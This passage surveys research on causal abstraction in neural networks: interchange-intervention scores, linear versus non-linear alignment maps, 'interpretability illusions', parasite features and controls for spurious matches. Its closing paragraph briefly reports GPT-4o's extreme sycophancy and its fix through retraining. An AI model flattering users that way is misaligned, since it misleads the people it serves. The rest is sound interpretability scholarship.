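The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a search could learn it from a limited set of examples, or that a learned map would work on other inputs. To test both, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment from the previous section, replacing the rotation in DAS with a RevNet, a type of neural network that can be run backwards. They measured IIA on examples they had not used for fitting.

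On a trained equality network, the algorithm with both comparisons scored nearly 100% in all three layers. But with linear maps its score dropped substantially in the third layer, so the conclusion about where the network holds the comparisons depends on the kind of map used. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network, which had not learned anything about equality.

The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If the text mentions Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a RevNet as the map, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

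These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of them. Without a swap, the algorithm names the right person, but the untrained model does not reliably do so. IIA doesn't measure this mismatch because the researchers averaged only over swaps, but comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy can expose it. When a model does better after a swap than before, the map may be solving the task itself. Sutter and colleagues note that even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

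The complexity of the map is also informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, but as training went on, RevNets with only one or two layers became enough. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to a perfect match only at the end. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to recover, but there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its score. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

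The version of the equality algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all comparisons for later stayed near 50% with every map, as it had with DAS. The theorem's assumptions seemed to hold, since 1,280,000 different inputs all produced different states. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the RevNet to 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but when they used 1,280,000, it scored no higher than 55% on the examples used for fitting. They also found that inputs with the same two comparison results could produce extremely similar states. The closest such pairs were roughly 20 to 45 times closer together than the closest pairs whose results differed. So the network still carried information about the objects, but the differences between states were too small for the RevNet to learn a map that worked in general.

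A further check, using new names, separated trained from untrained language models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared during fitting. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could not find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the RevNet still matched perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. But new inputs don't always expose a false match. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so nearly all those in the test were new, and the untrained network still scored over 80%.

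### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation allows a change of variables before comparing the network with the algorithm. They accept that with no limit on such changes, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They still consider this a useful minimal definition, because each match shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains what a network does.

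Their example is a small circuit for the same-or-different task. The objects are four bits, and 1 means true. The usual algorithm makes both comparisons before it answers. The circuit has one node for the first comparison and another that computes the final answer directly from all four bits, so no node holds the result of the second comparison.

On the inputs 1,1,0,1, the first comparison is 1, because the first two bits match, and the final answer is 0. We can recover the missing second comparison by checking whether these two values are equal. They aren't, so the second comparison is 0, which is right because the last two bits differ. This works for every input, so we can translate the circuit's two values into the algorithm's two comparisons. In this example, both pairs happen to be (1,0).

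Interventions also work if we translate before making the change and translate back afterward. Suppose we set the first comparison to 0. Both comparisons in the algorithm are then 0, so it outputs 1. In the circuit, overwriting only the node for the first comparison leaves the answer at 0. But if we change the translated pair to (0,0) and translate back, the first node becomes 0 and the answer node becomes 1, which matches the algorithm's output. Under the permissive definition, the circuit implements an algorithm with a variable that none of its nodes computes separately.

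Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really work this way. Geiger and colleagues attribute this reaction to what we expect from a good explanation. Suppose we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to manage shapes and arrows as well, provided she can tell up from down, because she can apply the same comparison to the arrows. The translation of the circuit gives no reason to expect this, since nothing in the circuit makes a second comparison that could take new symbols. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that predict what a system will do on new inputs, after further training, and on tasks that nobody has fully specified.

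By this standard, the algorithm with the higher score may not be the better explanation. A network might follow the usual algorithm except for one pair of objects that it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, but the simpler algorithm may predict more new cases, and it lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

The reply answers the triviality argument but weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm. If implementation is this easy, that claim no longer contradicts anyone who says that networks lack variables. The case against them must instead rest on a match that continues to hold on new inputs, and the dispute, as Marcus first framed it, was about generalisation. Researchers can test for such a match, as the experiment with new names shows.

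The standard is also incomplete. Geiger and colleagues don't specify how different the new inputs must be, and the untrained equality network shows that new examples of the same kind can be too easy a test. They suggest that the right restrictions on maps may vary with the system and the task. They also describe the maps behind the theorem as strikingly difficult to find. Maps were that hard to find for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not for the two comparisons when using the RevNet.

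### The case for linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, as DAS does. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks encode the variables they use as directions or flat subspaces of their activation space. The hypothesis is plausible because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so later neurons can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues also cite studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and game playing in which researchers found variables with linear maps. But those researchers assumed linearity from the start, so their results don't rule out non-linear variables.

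Requiring the map to be linear would also rule out the circuit with the missing comparison, because no linear function of two bits can compute whether they are equal. This restriction prevents trivial matches, but networks could still store information nonlinearly.

There is some evidence that networks do not always store variables in separate linear subspaces. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a series of symbols. In the networks' internal state, a vector's direction identified the symbol and its order of magnitude gave the symbol's position. If a symbol occurred twice, both copies lay on the same line, so separate linear subspaces could not isolate either one.

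The evidence for non-linear encoding is less clear in language models. Sutter and colleagues cite as strong evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate as a unit. Geiger and colleagues classify the circular case as linear but multidimensional. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly.

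Researchers using powerful maps can find variables that a network doesn't use, but with linear maps they can miss variables that are there, as may have happened with the carried digit in Llama-3.1.

### When data can single out an abstraction

Three papers from 2026 discuss what would justify choosing one algorithm over its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score shows that a hypothesis fits the interventions, but concluding that it describes the mechanism requires further assumptions. They list two for causal abstraction: that the correspondence survives intervention, and that the search finds real alignments rather than artefacts. They checked ten papers on the inner workings of networks, including two that use DAS or its extension. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part.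 Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so this doesn't measure how common the omission is.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, prove that under certain conditions the data determine much of the simple model, without anyone proposing an algorithm first. They assume that the detailed variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has a neuron that feeds into it alone and a neuron that only it drives. The pattern of influences between neurons then determines which neurons belong to which factor.

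The values of the factors are only partly determined, because we could relabel them, for instance by exchanging "true" and "false" throughout, without changing what the neurons do. On artificial systems built to satisfy the conditions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the factors' inputs or effects were linear, and 0.63 when neither was. We don't yet know whether trained language models have anchors for their important variables.

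In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that one network can match several algorithms, and ask instead whether two networks work in the same way. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. They count the two networks as equivalent if the internal states of one network's variants resemble those of the other network as closely as they resemble those of the original network.

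As a test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores, which run from 0 to 1, were high between networks that shared an algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier research had found use different internal mechanisms to name the recipient. On that task, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

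Networks that give nearly the same answers can differ measurably inside, and the differences correspond to the algorithms they use. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's states into another's, so their method could miss an algorithm that two networks share but encode in different non-linear ways.

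## The objection that a high match score can mislead

Linear maps can't act as look-up tables, so the theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't apply to them. But a swap can still put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and the network may then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. In that case, a high score would show what researchers can make the network do, but little about how it works without intervention.

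### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this error an "interpretability illusion". Their simplest example is a network that copies a number through three hidden neurons. The first holds the number but has an output weight of 0. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always 0. The third holds the number and has an output weight of 1, so it alone determines the output.

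Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, which gives hidden states of (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). We swap along a direction that weights the first two neurons equally and leaves out the third. This adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, so the base state becomes (3,2,1) and the output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, as the copying algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of numbers, so IIA is 100% even though the direction omits the only neuron doing the copying.

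The misleading direction combines a disconnected direction, whose value varies between inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant one, which can affect the output but normally has the same value for all inputs. Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, where many directions have no effect on anything later. They report a misleading direction in GPT-2, on the task of naming the person who receives something. It seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute very little. They also used DAS to find a direction that they consider a genuine encoding of the same information. It lies in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

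Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that sound explanations can also meet its definition. The test for an illusion splits a direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that affects the output, then swaps along the second part alone. If this has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron of the copying network, which both sides regard as sound. The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

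That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we stretch it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues expect stretching to widen the gap, but in this network stretching closes it. The misleading direction also passes when stretched, because its effective part points the same way. Both fail without stretching, so the test can't distinguish the two in this example.

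They also argue more generally, without relying on the arithmetic, that inputs cause variation throughout a layer, including in parts that later layers ignore. A direction that follows this variation will usually overlap with those parts. They also note that we can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, which copies the number in two ways. Makelov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which two parts of a layer both carry a variable and normally cancel out. They find it implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that pass a feature along.

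The GPT-2 evidence for this objection is weaker than the toy example. In the disputed layers, IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model got 91.6% of the answers right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the fall in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. On that measure, a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as about half the full effect, even though the model's answer stays the same. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layers. Choosing by IIA would therefore have led to the residual stream, which both sides consider a genuine location.

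### When gender controls the verb

Later work produced much larger effects from a connection that the model almost certainly doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Every subject in their sentences was singular, so a competent model of English should ignore the rule. Yet in Pythia-1b they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb.

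The map joins two directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs, here by gender, and a steering direction changes the output when the state moves along it, here from "is" towards "are". Pythia-1b handles both gender and number correctly in ordinary sentences, so it is no surprise that it has both directions. When the swap replaces a single coordinate, its effect on the base state is

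$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\ h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w$$

where r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it writes that difference. Under a rotation, r and w must be the same. Under other linear maps they can differ, so a map can read gender and write verb number.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, one for gender and one that makes the verb plural when it is above 0. A masculine subject gives (−1,−1) and a feminine one gives (1,−1), so both verbs are singular. Let the swap read the difference between source and base along r = (1,0) and write it along w = (1,1). Swapping a feminine source into a masculine base then adds 2×(1,1), which produces (1,1) and a plural verb. Swapping between two masculine subjects changes nothing. A rotation can't amplify the difference it reads, so it can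 move the masculine state toward a plural verb only as far as (0,0), which is on the boundary.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a model has both directions, they aren't parallel, and the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. Rotations can mislead in the same way, but only if the groups are further apart. The experiments used a map with slightly more freedom than a rotation. The researchers rotated the whole state, applied a linear map to two of the coordinates, and swapped one. In Qwen2-1.5B, this map changed the relative odds of the two verb forms by a factor of about 17 at its best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for this map and 13 for a rotation, so restricting the search to rotations didn't reduce the effect there.

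Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation of a model, so the error does no harm there. The second experiment is more troubling. The MIB benchmark had failed to locate a variable for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B using rotations, and the new map appeared to find it. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the schoolbook algorithm predicts. Carrying does affect the tens digit, so we can't dismiss this result on its face as we can the gender rule.

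Sutter and colleagues examined the plane formed by the two adjusted coordinates. They moved the model's state to points all over it and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they repeated the test on subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produced the matching verb form.

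With maps of the same kind, they could also make the carry signal change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and each map worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible algorithm for addition adds 3 because the units produced a carry. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model's state, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The small extra drop may mean that the subspace contributes something, but the model adds almost as accurately without it.

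This is strong evidence against the apparent carry variable, but it doesn't show that Llama-3.1 has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues say that the real one could still exist in a non-linear form. They also define a parasite feature as a link between "causally independent" directions, a term they admit to using informally. Deciding whether two directions in a large network are independent requires further evidence about how the network works, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

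### How language models add

A sceptic could grant that language models have intermediate variables and still deny that they follow an algorithm. On this view, a model adds correctly by combining many rules of thumb, each of which helps with some problems. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) defend this position in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In several models, including Llama-3 8B, they identified a small set of neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and promote answers that fit. An unordered combination of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts.

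Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B represent numbers as points on a helix. A point's position gives both the number's size and its place in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their points into the point for the sum, much as we can add angles on a clock face. Their account mainly covers addition, though they found that the helix also matters for subtraction and some other operations.

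In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Geiger and colleagues report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. This task differs from plain addition, and a cycle of ten last digits would be consistent with both base-10 addition and a helix.

The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 follows a rule of thumb, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle. The accounts disagree mainly about whether such neurons share an overall organisation. Even rules of thumb involve intermediate quantities, so an objector who falls back on them gives up the claim that networks have none. But the rules of thumb do count against the idea that a model adds as a child does on paper, as does the failure to find a genuine carry variable.

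A model might also use different procedures for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested this on the three-number addition task from the first section. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used DAS to look for each possible partial sum.

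Swapping x, y and z separately worked up to layer 4, so GPT-2 had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, no partial sum matched perfectly, but x + y matched better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z while it processes y.

Pîslar and colleagues then combined several algorithms into one causal model that uses different algorithms for different inputs. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the total. The trivial algorithm always scores 100% and explains nothing, so the researchers report how many inputs they can assign to the other algorithms at a given IIA. At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but there was no difference at 80%.

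The gain was clearer on a second task, which used 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Single algorithms covered at most half of the expressions with perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

These combinations describe the network more accurately, but they predict less than a single algorithm would. The search assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed, and it returns a list of inputs instead of a rule for when the model uses each algorithm. Both tasks are also so small that the researchers tested every possible input, so there are no new inputs on which to check the assignments. If we allow enough algorithms, each covering a few inputs, the result is hard to distinguish from a collection of rules of thumb.

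### Which errors the controls detect

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and it found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks produces similar findings. In their own example, a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a BERT model with random weights. They propose also running every analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

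This control detects a map or probe that solves the task itself, as the RevNets did on untrained Pythia models. Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar". The control probably wouldn't detect a parasite feature, which needs a direction that reliably changes the output in a meaningful way. Training creates such directions, so a parasite feature could work in the trained network and fail in the untrained one, as a real variable would.

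Removing the subspace is a better check for parasites, because it shows whether the network depends on that subspace in normal operation. But removal can make a real variable look unused, since language models sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also works only on tasks the model can already do, so Sutter and colleagues couldn't use it on the gender rule, which Pythia-1b never followed.

Testing a map on new inputs shows whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticize a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. To pass that test, the direction only has to make the model return the source's answer.

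But a parasite feature can pass this check. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to Llama-3.1 8B that let the topic of a short review, entertainment or food, control whether the model called it positive or negative. They fitted the map on words such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it with new adjectives and new topic words such as "concert" and "breakfast". The swap still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. So Alpaca's good results on a new price range make it unlikely that its map had fitted particular prompts, but they don't exclude a parasite.

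Another option is to disturb the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation, using systems whose correct explanation was known. In six tests with planted faults, IIA detected two, while a score that also changed the supposedly irrelevant variables detected all six. However, the researchers built the alignment maps by hand, so we don't know how well this score would detect errors in maps found by a search.

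Even when a match is sound, researchers need to test enough swaps of the right kind to show it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for these scores. Its simplest formula requires 738 randomly chosen swaps to estimate IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That formula no longer holds if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it, so the paper also provides intervals that allow for this.

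The choice of swaps can matter far more than their number. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a simplified network matched the original in 99% of swaps when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being replaced, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. A confidence interval can show how precise either figure is, but Asiaee points out that it can't show that the simplified model captures the real causal structure.

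### Predicting what a model will do

If a model really uses a mechanism, the state of that mechanism should help us predict the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. Huang, Potts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks involving symbol manipulation, factual knowledge and following instructions.

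One method checks whether the important causal variables are present in the model's internal state. The other reads the values of those variables and bases its prediction on them. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

This is the most direct reply to the charge that matches are artefacts, because a subspace that the model doesn't use has no obvious reason to predict its mistakes. The reply isn't decisive, since an unused subspace could still happen to vary with whatever makes a problem hard. The evidence is stronger when the same variable also passes the removal test. An algorithm should also predict which wrong answer the model will give, which is harder than predicting that the answer will be wrong.

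In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists keep studying harder ones. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is right.

Potts acknowledges that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of GPT-4o's internal mechanisms helped to detect or fix its extreme sycophancy. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.
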